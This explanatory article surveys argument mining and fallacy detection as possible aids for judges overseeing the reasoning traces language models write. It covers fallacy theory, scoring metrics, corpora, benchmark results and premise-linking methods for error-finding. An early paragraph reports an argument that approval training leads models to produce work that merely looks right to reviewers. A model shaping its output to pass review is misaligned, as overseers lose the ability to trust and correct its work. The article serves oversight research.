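# Can fallacy detection and argument mining support oversight of AI reasoning?

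## Arguments, fallacies and the job of checking a model's reasoning

Argument mining and fallacy detection are two branches of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Argument-mining software identifies the claims in a text, the reasons given for them, and the links of support or attack between them. Fallacy-detection software flags arguments that seem sound but aren't. Researchers built both to analyze what people write and say, such as political debates, news articles and Reddit threads. Large language models now write out long stretches of reasoning too, and somebody has to decide whether to believe it. Whether either tool helps with that is still an open question.

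The judge may be a person or another model. The judge reads a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before or with its answer, and must accept or reject it. This is hard when the model knows more about the subject than the judge does. A judge who could not have solved the problem gets several pages of fluent working, and the fluency does not show whether any given step is true.

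Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 to mean making good use of limited human supervision when training AI. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had shifted the emphasis to supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and says there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

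Most of the proposed protocols, including debate between models, are meant to help a judge find errors. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that experiments have mostly scored whether the judge reached the right verdict, and much less often whether the judge found the actual problem. A judge who rejects a bad proof because the notation looks odd would get full marks for the verdict but none for localisation (naming the step where the error occurs).

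There are reasons to expect the errors to be hard to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about AI agents that do safety research, but much of its argument also applies here. Training on human approval pushes a model towards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are worst at catching. Some will not look like human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Some arguments may also be too hard for any human reader to assess. This is mostly a forecast, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. But if errors do shift in this way, any method that works from a list of familiar human mistakes will become less useful.

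### Arguments, schemes and critical questions

An argument is a claim and the premises someone offers to support it. People rarely state all the premises. *MAFALDA*, a benchmark for fallacy detection (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), gives the example "Socrates is mortal because he is human", which omits the premise that all humans are mortal. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Readers have to supply the missing premise themselves, and two readers may supply different ones.

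A formal fallacy is an argument that fails because of its form. An example is "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained." The conclusion would still not follow if rain and streets were replaced with anything else. An informal fallacy fails because of its content, relevance or context, so nobody can spot it without knowing what the words are about. An old textbook example concludes that death must be happiness because each is "the end of life", but "end" means a finish in the case of death and a purpose in the case of happiness.

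Most everyday reasoning would fail a test of strict deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and people could not manage without it. Argumentation schemes are an attempt to describe such reasoning. A scheme is a reusable pattern of inference that people can use well or badly, and each scheme comes with critical questions, the checks that an argument of that pattern must survive. The philosopher Douglas Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, works through the scheme for expert opinion. A source is an expert in some subject; the source asserts a proposition within that subject; so the proposition is true. The six questions that go with it are, roughly:

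- How credible is this person as an expert?
- Is the person an expert in the field the claim belongs to?
- What exactly did the person say that implies the claim?
- Is the person trustworthy?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does the person have evidence?

Suppose somebody argues that summers will keep getting hotter because a named climatologist says so. Climatologists can be wrong, but this is a decent argument because it gives a listener a reason to believe the claim. If the person cited is a talk-show host instead, textbooks call the argument an appeal to unqualified authority. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) uses this pair to show how closely a fallacy can resemble a decent argument. The wording barely changes, and the text may not mention the difference that matters, which is whether the person cited is an expert.

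Learning that the host knows nothing about climate removes the reason to believe the host's claim, but it does not show that summers will get cooler. Walton borrows the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutters, which give grounds for denying a claim, and undercutters, which break the link between the claim and its support. In Pollock's example, an observer sees an object that looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so. A successful charge of fallacy is usually an undercutter, so a fallacious trace may still end in the right answer, and a judge must do further work to show that the answer is wrong.

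### What makes an argument a fallacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* initially defines a fallacy as an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". Making this precise has proved hard. In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin attacked the textbook treatment of fallacies as debased and dogmatic, and reported the standard definition as an argument that seems valid but is not. That definition excludes begging the question, which is on every list of fallacies, because an argument that assumes its own conclusion is deductively valid. It can also count good arguments as fallacies, since many of them, including the climatologist's, are deductively invalid.

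Walton's replacement defines a fallacy as an argument, or something that purports to be one, that falls short of some standard of correctness, occurs in a dialogue, has a semblance of correctness, and seriously interferes with the dialogue's purpose. Other philosophers object to the semblance condition because an argument that fools one reader may not fool the next. Ralph Johnson proposed replacing it with frequency, so that a fallacy is a mistake people make often enough to be worth learning about. Johnson and Anthony Blair also offered a more practical ideal, the cogent argument, whose premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it.

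Computer scientists have often used simpler definitions. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this makes every appeal to an expert a fallacy, however well qualified the expert, along with most scientific inference. Singh and colleagues follow Walton and count an appeal to a real expert as "valid", meaning only that it commits no fallacy. Detectors built on these two definitions should disagree about whether the appeal to the climatologist is a fallacy.

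A more radical objection holds that the named fallacies are not types of bad argument. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, pose a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. One example is *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, inferring that A caused B because B came after A. As a strict deduction this is invalid, but hardly anyone reasons that way outside a textbook. The looser version, "B followed A, so A plausibly caused B", is common, but many instances of it are reasonable. Someone who eats wild mushrooms and feels sick a few hours later has good reason to suspect the mushrooms. Someone who takes a homeopathic pill and recovers from a cold three days later has much weaker grounds for crediting the pill. The two inferences have the same form but differ in strength because of what the reasoner knows about toxins, water, and how untreated colds progress.

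Boudry has since restated the case for general readers in Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*. Boudry sent students to look for fallacies in newspapers and debates, and they began to see them everywhere, but most of their examples turned out on a second look not to be fallacies. One teacher's experience is weak evidence that real fallacies are rare. The point about form is much stronger, because the worked cases establish it. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford reach a similar conclusion using probability theory. On their account, an argument's strength depends on how believable the claim was beforehand, the evidence and the rival explanations, so arguments of the same type can range from worthless to excellent.

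Walton could accept most of this, since the critical questions exist to separate good instances from bad ones. But someone still has to answer them, and the answer to "is this person an expert in the field?" depends on facts outside the text. Software that sees only the text, and has learned only what appeals to authority look like, is in the same position as Boudry's students.

### Three things a checker can ask

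A checker can ask whether the reasoning is well organised, whether each step follows from what came before, and whether the premises are true. Reasoning can pass one of these tests and fail another. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) survey methods for scoring reasoning traces in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. They use much the same three criteria, which they call coherence, validity and groundedness, and add a fourth, utility, for whether a step helps to reach the correct answer.

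The first kind of problem is in how a trace is organised. If a trace contains the line "Next, we add 42 to 16" and nothing earlier explains the 42, the trace is missing a step, even if 42 turns out to be the right number. Argument mining addresses this kind of problem because it recovers which statements support which. It was not built to tell good support from bad, so correct maps of the climatologist's argument and the talk-show host's would have the same boxes and the same arrow.

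Formal logic and natural language inference both deal with whether a step follows. In natural language inference, a model decides if one sentence follows from another. For mathematics, researchers have also trained process reward models, which score a solution one step at a time. Fallacy detection also checks whether a step follows, but its categories come from everyday persuasion. They include slippery slopes and attacks on character, but not mathematical errors such as a dropped minus sign.

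Fact verification checks whether premises are true, usually by comparing a statement with a source. Groundedness, as Lee and Hockenmaier define it, is narrower than truth. It requires only that a step agree with the question and any documents supplied with it, so a step that repeats an error in those documents would pass.

Unstated premises make it hard to distinguish a bad step from a false premise. For example, a trace might contain the sentence "f is continuous on the open interval from 0 to 1, so f has a maximum there." The theorem behind this step requires a closed interval, one that includes its endpoints, and f(x) = x is a counterexample. As written, the step does not follow. If we add the missing premise that every continuous function on a bounded interval has a maximum, the step follows, but the added premise is false. Either way this is a technical error, a false step that takes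 subject knowledge or calculation to detect. The sentence is tidy and on topic, and its tone would not alert a reader to the error.

Checking the final answer can't replace checking the reasoning, because a model can reach a correct answer through invalid steps. Lee and Hockenmaier cite results from ProcessBench, a test of error-finding in mathematics, in which invalid traces with correct answers were common on hard problems, with the rate reaching 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level questions. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that evaluators should assess the validity of the trace separately, because answer accuracy does little to show where a model's reasoning went wrong.

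### How to read the scores

Studies of detectors report a few different statistics, and the choice among them can reverse a conclusion. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two automated judges on 1,000 items, 83 of which actually violated a safety rule. The same arithmetic applies if the 83 are flawed arguments.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught (of 83) | 63 | 47 |
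| Acceptable items wrongly flagged (of 917) | 133 | 69 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| False-positive rate | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Recall is the share of bad items that the judge catches. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. F1 ignores the good items that the judge correctly leaves alone, so a program that flags everything still scores 0.67 on a test set that is half fallacies. When there are several classes, macro-F1 is the plain average of their F1 scores, so a rare fallacy counts as much as a common one.

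The false-positive rate is the share of good items that the judge wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items passed. A program that flags everything gets 0.5 on this measure, the same as coin-tossing, whatever the mix of good and bad items.

Judge B scores higher on F1, but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare how often different models misbehave, and balanced accuracy is the better guide for that. An overseer with one afternoon to follow up flags might reasonably choose B. The share of flags that are real also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 items in 1,000 were bad, Judge A, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would catch about 8 and raise about 144 false alarms, so roughly one flag in twenty would be real. A detector faces a similarly low base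 rate when it checks a long trace in which nearly every step is correct.

All of these scores assume that the labels are correct. For fallacies, the labels come from people, who can disagree, so dataset builders also report inter-annotator agreement. Raw percentages overstate this agreement because some of it happens by chance. If two annotators each call 90 out of 100 arguments sound, they would agree on about 82 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the annotators agreed on 86 arguments, kappa would be (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but is calculated from disagreements, and it can handle missing labels and any number of annotators.

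In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) warns against reading them as absolute grades. The usual verbal scale, from "poor" to "almost perfect", has no universally accepted thresholds, and kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. Scores from different measures or different tasks are not always comparable. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are right. Two annotators who both believe that every appeal to an expert is a fallacy will agree on the wrong label for the appeal to the climatologist.

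## How argument mining extracts claims, premises and their links

An argument-mining system usually outputs a graph, with statements as nodes and arrows for support or attack. Most systems first split the text into units, then decide which units are claims or premises, and finally decide which units support or attack others.

### From a paragraph to a graph

A paragraph about household rubbish shows how this works. It comes from the Microtexts, a collection of very short arguments, and Savingy and Yun (2025), in *AMELIA*, reproduce it with its annotated graph. In paraphrase, its five units are:

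1. Sorting your rubbish all the time is a nuisance.
2. The kitchen smells of three separate bags, each meant for a different bin.
3. Germany still creates far too much waste.
4. Burning things that could be recycled squanders resources.
5. Berliners should lead the way in sorting waste.

Segmentation means finding the boundaries between these units. Splitting at full stops would not be enough, because units 3 and 4 are two halves of one sentence in the original. The next step is to label each unit. Unit 5 is the claim, and the other four are premises for or against it. Most texts also contain greetings, background and asides, which a system should label as neither claim nor premise.

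Then the system has to link the units. Unit 2 supports unit 1, since the smelly bags are part of what makes sorting a nuisance. Unit 1 attacks unit 5, because a nuisance is a reason not to do something. In units 3 and 4, the writer concedes that sorting is a nuisance but denies that this is a good enough reason to stop. Together these two units attack the link between units 1 and 5, which makes them an undercutter in Pollock's sense, and their arrow in the graph points to another arrow. Many corpora (collections of labelled text) allow only support and attack between units, so their annotators would probably have to record units 3 and 4 as plain support for unit 5.

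*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha et al., 2026) builds graphs like this by prompting a language model separately for each stage. The software picks out the main conclusion and prompts the model to identify which units support or attack it. It then does the same for each of those units until none are left. An optional step supplies unstated premises. One test argument was that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The model added the premise that the teacher must do what the board demands. A judge would want to see a hidden premise like that, though the step can also produce trivial ones.

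The software does not allow loops in the graph. It searches for a unit's premises only among units it has not yet placed, and if a loop appears later, it merges the units involved into one. A circular argument in the text would therefore not appear as a circle in the graph, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect begging the question this way.

### How an early mistake spreads

If the software treats units 1 and 2 as a single unit, the support link between them disappears. The attack on unit 5 then starts from a unit that doesn't match the annotators' version, so a strict scorer marks that link wrong too. If the software misses unit 5 altogether, every link in the graph is lost or left disconnected.

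Pirozelli and colleagues measured this effect by running their system twice on each of two standard corpora. In one run the system found the units itself, and in the other it received the units human annotators had marked. All scores are F1.

| | Medical abstracts, own units | Medical abstracts, human units | Student essays, own units | Student essays, human units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding units | 0.60 | given | 0.33 | given |
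| Labelling units | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Linking units | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.004 | 0.23 |

Some of the sharp drop is due to the scoring, which requires an exact match with the annotators' boundaries. The same system scored much higher on 42 textbook arguments, where the person checking the output ignored small differences in wording. It scored 0.76 for finding units and identified the right conclusion 92.5% of the time. But those arguments were short, averaging about 330 characters, and Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the graphs varied considerably between runs.

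They report that the 0.52 for linking beats the 0.40 from an earlier system by Morio and colleagues, but the comparison isn't fair because the earlier system had to find its own units. On the essays, the earlier system scored 0.56, more than double the newer one's score with perfect units, so bad segmentation can't be the whole problem.

In conversations, the hardest part is working out which units are linked. Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, tested several systems on the BBC programme Question Time, Reddit threads about the 2016 US presidential debates, and conversations between players solving a mystery together. They counted a unit as found if it overlapped the human-marked version by half. One of the best systems, a prompted 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, found 64% of the units in Question Time but only 22% of the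 links. It found 17% of the links on Reddit and 8% in the mystery game.

When a system paired two units correctly, it nearly always recognised support and did fairly well on attack. The usual failure was missing the pair. The models proposed few links, mostly between neighbouring units, although about a quarter of the links on Reddit and in the game join units at least three sentences apart. Long-range links also matter in reasoning traces, where a step can depend on a result from pages earlier.

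### The corpora and how far annotators agree

Researchers most often test argument mining systems on a set of student essays that Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych published in its current form in 2017. The students had posted the essays online for feedback. *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) describes them as better organised and more clearly signposted than the transcripts of US presidential debates, which form a much larger corpus. There are also corpora for court rulings, medicine and online debate. Several later studies reuse these corpora, including *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) and *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026).

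| Corpus | Text | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive Essays | Student essays | 402 essays; 2,257 claims and 3,832 premises | Major claim, claim, premise; support, attack |
| ECHR | European Court of Human Rights case law | 42 documents | Premise, conclusion; related or not |
| AbstRCT | Abstracts of medical trials | 500 texts | Major claim, claim, premise; support, attack, partial attack |
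| UKP | Web texts on eight disputed topics | About 25,000 sentences | For, against, no argument |
| US election debates | Transcripts, 1960 to 2016 | About 29,000 claims and 26,000 premises | Claim, premise |
| US2016reddit | Reddit threads | 152 threads as filtered by Bhargava and colleagues; 1,666 units | Support (895), attack (361) |

Annotators agree reasonably well on components in the essays. Stab and Gurevych report an upper bound on human performance of 0.886 F1 for finding and labelling them. For UKP, where seven crowd workers labelled each sentence, Pietroń and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Annotators appear to agree less on links. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), three coders with expertise in EU politics decided whether one argument from the European Parliament attacked another, supported it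 or did neither. Kappas for their agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.54.

These figures suggest that people agree less about links than about components, but they come from different texts and use different statistics. A proper test would have the same annotators label both components and links in the same documents.

There are good reasons to expect a gap, though. Annotators who disagree about the units can't fully agree about the links between them. There are also far more possible links than units. An essay in the Stab and Gurevych corpus averages about 15 units, which makes 210 ordered pairs. And a link often depends on something unstated. One Reddit thread in Bhargava and colleagues' study contains the remarks "You are wrong" and "he's killing it", and a reader needs the later turns to see how they connect.

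Context also matters for labelling single units, because a statement is a premise only in relation to some claim. *Argumentation-Based Person-Tailored Storytelling for Older Adults* (2026) tested a classifier on units from generated stories. The classifier's F1 for premises was 0.11 when it was given each unit alone and 0.65 when it was given the whole story.

### From hand-built features to language models

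Early systems used features that researchers designed by hand, such as grammatical patterns and signal words like "because", and a statistical model learned how much weight to give each one. Around 2019 researchers began switching to encoders such as BERT, neural networks that have already learned from large amounts of text to represent each word in its context. Researchers turn an encoder into an argument detector by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. More recent systems use generative language models, either with a prompt alone or after fine-tuning on written instructions paired with correct outputs.

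On the essays, some newer models have scored lower than an older one. Stab and Gurevych's feature-based system of 2017 scored 0.867 for finding and labelling components, while the fine-tuned encoders that Elguendouze and colleagues tried, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, scored only 0.69 and 0.71. Their own system is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fine-tuned to copy out the text while inserting tags around claims and premises. It scored 0.893, slightly above the human ceiling.

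That figure comes from the main scoring method, which leaves out the parts of the model's output that no longer line up with the original text. The model copied only 92% of the text exactly. When Elguendouze and colleagues realigned the texts so that more of the output counted, the score fell to 0.845. They still describe the model as ahead of the strongest earlier system, but 0.845 is below 0.867. The newer approach has a clearer advantage over encoders on messy text such as the presidential debates, where the fine-tuned language models scored between 0.71 and 0.76 and both encoders scored 0.47.

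Progress on UKP has been steadier. Pietroń and colleagues report that older neural networks reached at most 45% accuracy, BERT about 58%, and a combination of BERT and GPT-4 68.5%. GPT-5.2, prompted without special training, reaches 78.0%. It reaches 91.9% on Args.me, a collection of debate-site arguments, but there it only has to choose between for and against. Asking the question in several wordings and taking a vote typically adds two to eight points, so a single prompt can be unreliable. GPT-5.2 and the other models shared some weaknesses, including trouble with implicit criticism and complex argument structures.

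Small models need fine-tuning. Savingy and Yun gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model two arguments and asked whether the first attacked the second, supported it or was unrelated. The model scored 28% from the prompt alone, 36% with a few examples, and 87% after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on this task alone made the model worse at telling claims from premises. It scored 51% on that task, down from 74% before fine-tuning. Training one model on all eight of their tasks together avoided this drop, with almost no loss of accuracy.

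### What the scores look like by task

ArgBench is the broadest comparison so far. Ajjour and colleagues converted 33 older datasets into 46 tasks, 16 of them in argument mining, and tested eleven models. GPT-4.1 did best on the mining tasks, averaging an F1 of 0.60 when its prompt included four worked examples and 0.54 without them. It also averaged 0.54 when asked to reason step by step. GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models, so current systems could probably score higher.

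| Task | Best system in the study | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a debate-site argument is for or against (Pietroń and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, prompted | 91.9% accuracy |
| Classify the relation between two given arguments (Savingy and Yun) | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on all tasks | 88% |
| Find and label components in essays (Elguendouze and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.85 to 0.89 macro-F1 |
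| Say whether a sentence argues for, against or neither (Pietroń and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, prompted | 78.0% accuracy |
| Average of 16 mining tasks (Ajjour and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, four examples | 0.60 macro-F1 |
| Find exact unit boundaries in web discussions (Ajjour and colleagues) | Mistral 22B, fine-tuned | 0.27 F1 |

The rows use different measures, so small gaps between them mean little. But scores are highest where someone has already prepared the units and the system only chooses a label. An overseer with a raw document has no prepared units. Bhargava and colleagues' test comes closest to that situation, because systems had to produce the whole graph, and they missed most of the links.

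ArgBench also tested whether skill at one task carries over to another. Ajjour and colleagues fine-tuned models on every task except one, then tested them on the one left out. Mistral's score for finding unit boundaries dropped from 0.27 to 0.17, even though its training included three other datasets for the same job.

### Do the models learn arguments or datasets?

In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested whether a detector that does well on one corpus also does well on others. They reviewed 52 datasets published between 2008 and 2024 and kept 17 that were large enough, that they could reproduce, and that they could convert to labels for whether a sentence contains an argument. These datasets cover essays, medical abstracts, Wikipedia, earnings calls, tweets and presidential debates, and contain about 345,000 sentences. From each dataset, they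 drew 850 sentences with an argument and 850 without.

They then trained four encoders on each dataset in turn and tested them on all 17. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are standard models, while WRAP had extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on new topics. When the training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the best macro-F1 scores averaged 0.79. When they came from different datasets, 97% of the results fell below that average, 62% fell below 0.65, and 8% fell below 0.5, roughly what guessing would give on balanced data. A few transfers worked well. BERT, for example, scored 0.82 on medical abstracts after training on scientific papers about sustainable development.

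The four models averaged between 0.63 and 0.66 when trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 when trained on a single dataset. They still scored below the best same-dataset result in every case.

To find out what the models had learned, Feger and colleagues repeated the experiments after deleting punctuation, function words and connectives such as "because", about half the words in each sentence. One essay sentence, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily", became "increase routes people transport easily". A person would struggle to say whether that is an argument, but the models' scores barely changed. The best same-dataset score fell from 0.89 to 0.87 on medical abstracts, from 0.79 to 0.78 on UKP, and from 0.78 to 0.73 on the essays. In the transfer tests, RoBERTa's average did not change. WRAP's fell the most, by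 0.05, which suggests that it had made some use of the deleted words.

The likely explanation is that the models had learned which topics go with which label. Within the datasets, sentences with and without arguments were similar in length and grammar but used largely different content words. On one dataset, models instead learned real signals of argument, but only the five markers, including "so", "if" and "but", that its builders had used to choose the arguments. These models scored 0.96 with the markers and at most 0.59 without them, and they transferred poorly to other datasets.

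In a well-known precedent from 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements connects them. BERT had scored 77%, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao showed that it relied on cues such as the word "not", and when they rebalanced the data to make those cues useless, its score fell to chance. ArgBench includes the original version of the test. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scores 0.91 on it, but could be relying on the same cues.

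Feger and colleagues' subtitle, "Models learn datasets, not arguments", is a little too strong. The datasets define arguments differently. Some count any sentence with a claim, while others require evidence or reasoning, so a model that had perfectly learned one definition would score lower under another. Feger and colleagues accept that shortcuts are not the only cause of the drop in scores. Content words can also be legitimate evidence of an argument when it has no connective such as "because". The study tested only encoders, not large generative models.

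Touché's public competition *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026) dealt with two of these points. It gave teams ten of the same datasets for training, along with source documents and, where available, the annotators' guidelines. The organisers ranked the systems on 340 new test sentences from a Twitter dataset. Each sentence had one label for each of three sets of guidelines, so a system had to apply the definition it was given. The scores below are average macro-F1.

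| System | New test | Ten familiar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B, prompted | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Hybrid that chooses a method for each dataset | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The fine-tuned Mistral model had the best score of any entry on the familiar datasets and the worst on the new test. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the new material than on the old, while Feger and colleagues' encoders did the reverse. The study of the European Parliament also found that large reasoning models given only a prompt beat smaller fine-tuned ones on new data. One small test on tweets can't show that the problem has gone away, but it suggests that large models rely less on patterns specific to one corpus.

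Large models may rely more on being told what to look for. GPT-5.2's worst result, 0.48, was on company earnings calls, and Touché's published sample entry for that dataset has no guidelines. The fine-tuned systems, which could learn the annotators' habits from examples, scored 0.67 there. For a new kind of text, such as a reasoning trace, giving a large model an exact definition of a claim would probably work better than reusing a detector trained on student essays.

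## Applying argument mining to the reasoning a model writes

A student essay presents the result of earlier thinking, while a reasoning trace is often closer to rough notes. The model tries an approach, drops it, rechecks a sum, and then uses a figure from several pages back. In a survey reported in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), four of nine experienced users had trouble connecting conclusions to premises in such a trace.

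In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that annotation schemes for essays and news don't fit the reasoning a model writes. The schemes have no label for verification, which finished writing rarely contains. Essays also often state a claim before defending it, whereas a model writes from left to right, so each step can draw only on the text before it.

Their own scheme has eight labels for steps, including planning, reasoning, reflection and assumption, and 14 for links, including "verify", "backtrack" and "attack". Assumptions need a separate label because a proof by contradiction starts from a statement that the writer expects to be false, and a checker would be wrong to flag that statement as an error.

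Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models check their work often, with an average of 19.1 mid-trace checks and 6.1 checks of a finished answer per trace. Among the steps that a model explicitly corrected after a mid-trace check, 64% were logically correct before the correction and 84% after.

### One long check or several short ones

Suppose a model has to solve this problem. A hall has 12 rows of 15 seats. On Friday it sells 80% of the seats at £10 each, and on Saturday it sells all of them at £8 each. What is its revenue per seat over the two nights?

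| Step | What the model writes | Earlier steps used | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hall has 12 × 15 = 180 seats. | None | Sound |
| 2 | On Friday it sold 80% of them, which is 134. | 1 | False |
| 3 | Friday's takings were 134 × £10 = £1,340. | 2 | Rests on step 2 |
| 4 | Saturday's takings were 180 × £8 = £1,440. | 1 | Sound |
| 5 | The total was £1,340 + £1,440 = £2,780. | 3, 4 | Rests on step 2 |
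| 6 | Per seat, that is £2,780 ÷ 180, or about £15.44. | 1, 5 | Rests on step 2 |

Since 80% of 180 is 144, step 2 is the first false step, and the right answer is £16. The links let a checker assess each step separately. Checking step 4, for example, requires only the question and step 1. Steps 3, 5 and 6 pass this kind of check because their arithmetic is right given the numbers they start from. But the links trace all three back to step 2, so they lose their support. Anyone repairing the solution can keep steps 1 and 4, which don't depend on step 2.

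The saving grows with the length of the trace. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model QwQ-32B wrote traces averaging 456 steps. Lee and colleagues found that a step typically draws on 1.3 to 2.0 earlier steps, so a trace of that length would have roughly 600 to 900 links, compared with more than 100,000 pairs of steps. However, finding the links still requires searching everything before each step.

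Most methods ask a language model to do this. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) prompts the model to list only direct dependencies, rate its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and leave out any below 0.3. In the hall example, step 6 depends on step 1 both directly, for the figure of 180, and indirectly, through steps 4 and 5. The argument-mining system of Pirozelli and colleagues has an optional clean-up stage that deletes a direct link whenever a longer route joins the same two statements, which makes the diagram of an essay easier to read. In the hall example, this stage would delete the link from step 1 to step 6, and a checker would see a division by 180 with no source for the number.

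### How much premise linking helps

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this idea in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify that step.

They tried two ways of finding a step's premises. The first shows a model the solution so far and asks for all the premises of the next step at once. The second asks about each earlier step separately, which takes many more queries and was less precise. For correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o's precision was 89% with the first and 75% with the second. The second scored lower because the model often accepted steps as premises when they mattered only indirectly.

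Their method, PARC, then runs three checks. A model checks each step alone for mathematical errors, then checks it with its premises for logical errors. Finally, a search through the graph finds steps that passed both checks but rest on a false premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call these accumulation errors, and they include steps 3, 5 and 6 of the hall example.

The researchers tested PARC on 607 solutions written by a small Llama model. Some had right answers, some had wrong ones, and in others GPT-4o had planted an error in a correct solution and adjusted the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked about a tenth of the data and found problems with 4 of 71 premise annotations and 5 of 71 error annotations. The accuracy figures therefore mostly measure agreement with o1-preview, which appears fairly reliable.

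The results below are for MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns give the share of steps that each model correctly labelled as sound, false, or resting on a false step.

| Model | Premise recall | Premise precision | Accuracy, whole solution so far | Accuracy, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 51% | 60% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
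| Qwen 2.5 32B | 89% | 73% | 65% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 69% | 67% | 76% |

Recall matters more than precision in finding premises, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to check, while an extra one only adds some reading. The larger models found most premises and improved at labelling errors by about 6 to 10 points, but the smallest model got worse. For three of the larger models, Mukherjee and colleagues also replaced the model's own premises with o1-preview's, which usually made little difference.

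The results look worse when broken down by type of step. The breakdown covers grade-school solutions with wrong final answers, and each cell shows accuracy with the whole solution so far, then with premises only.

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 97% → 89% | 96% → 94% |
| False | 61% → 75% | 48% → 55% |
| Resting on a false step | 12% → 58% | 13% → 45% |

The largest gains are in the bottom row, where most of the result comes from the graph search once the model has found a false step. The middle row matters more to an overseer looking for the first false step, and there GPT-4o gained only seven points. But the top row shows that Llama raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging about 3 in 100 sound steps when it saw the whole solution and 11 in 100 when it saw only premises. In a trace of several hundred mostly sound steps, the higher rate could mean dozens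 of false alarms.

The comparison also changes two things at once. In the baseline, the model had to choose among all the error types in a single answer, whereas PARC split the task into separate questions and hid irrelevant text. Some of the improvement may come from the splitting alone.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, provide some evidence for that. On ProcessBench, they had a model check solutions one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs that had already passed still in view, and stop at the first failure. Nobody had to extract any premises. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B on the MATH problems:

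| Method | First false step found | Sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution in one go | 33% | 96% |
| PARC | 54% | 87% |
| One paragraph at a time, earlier text in view | 61% | 89% |

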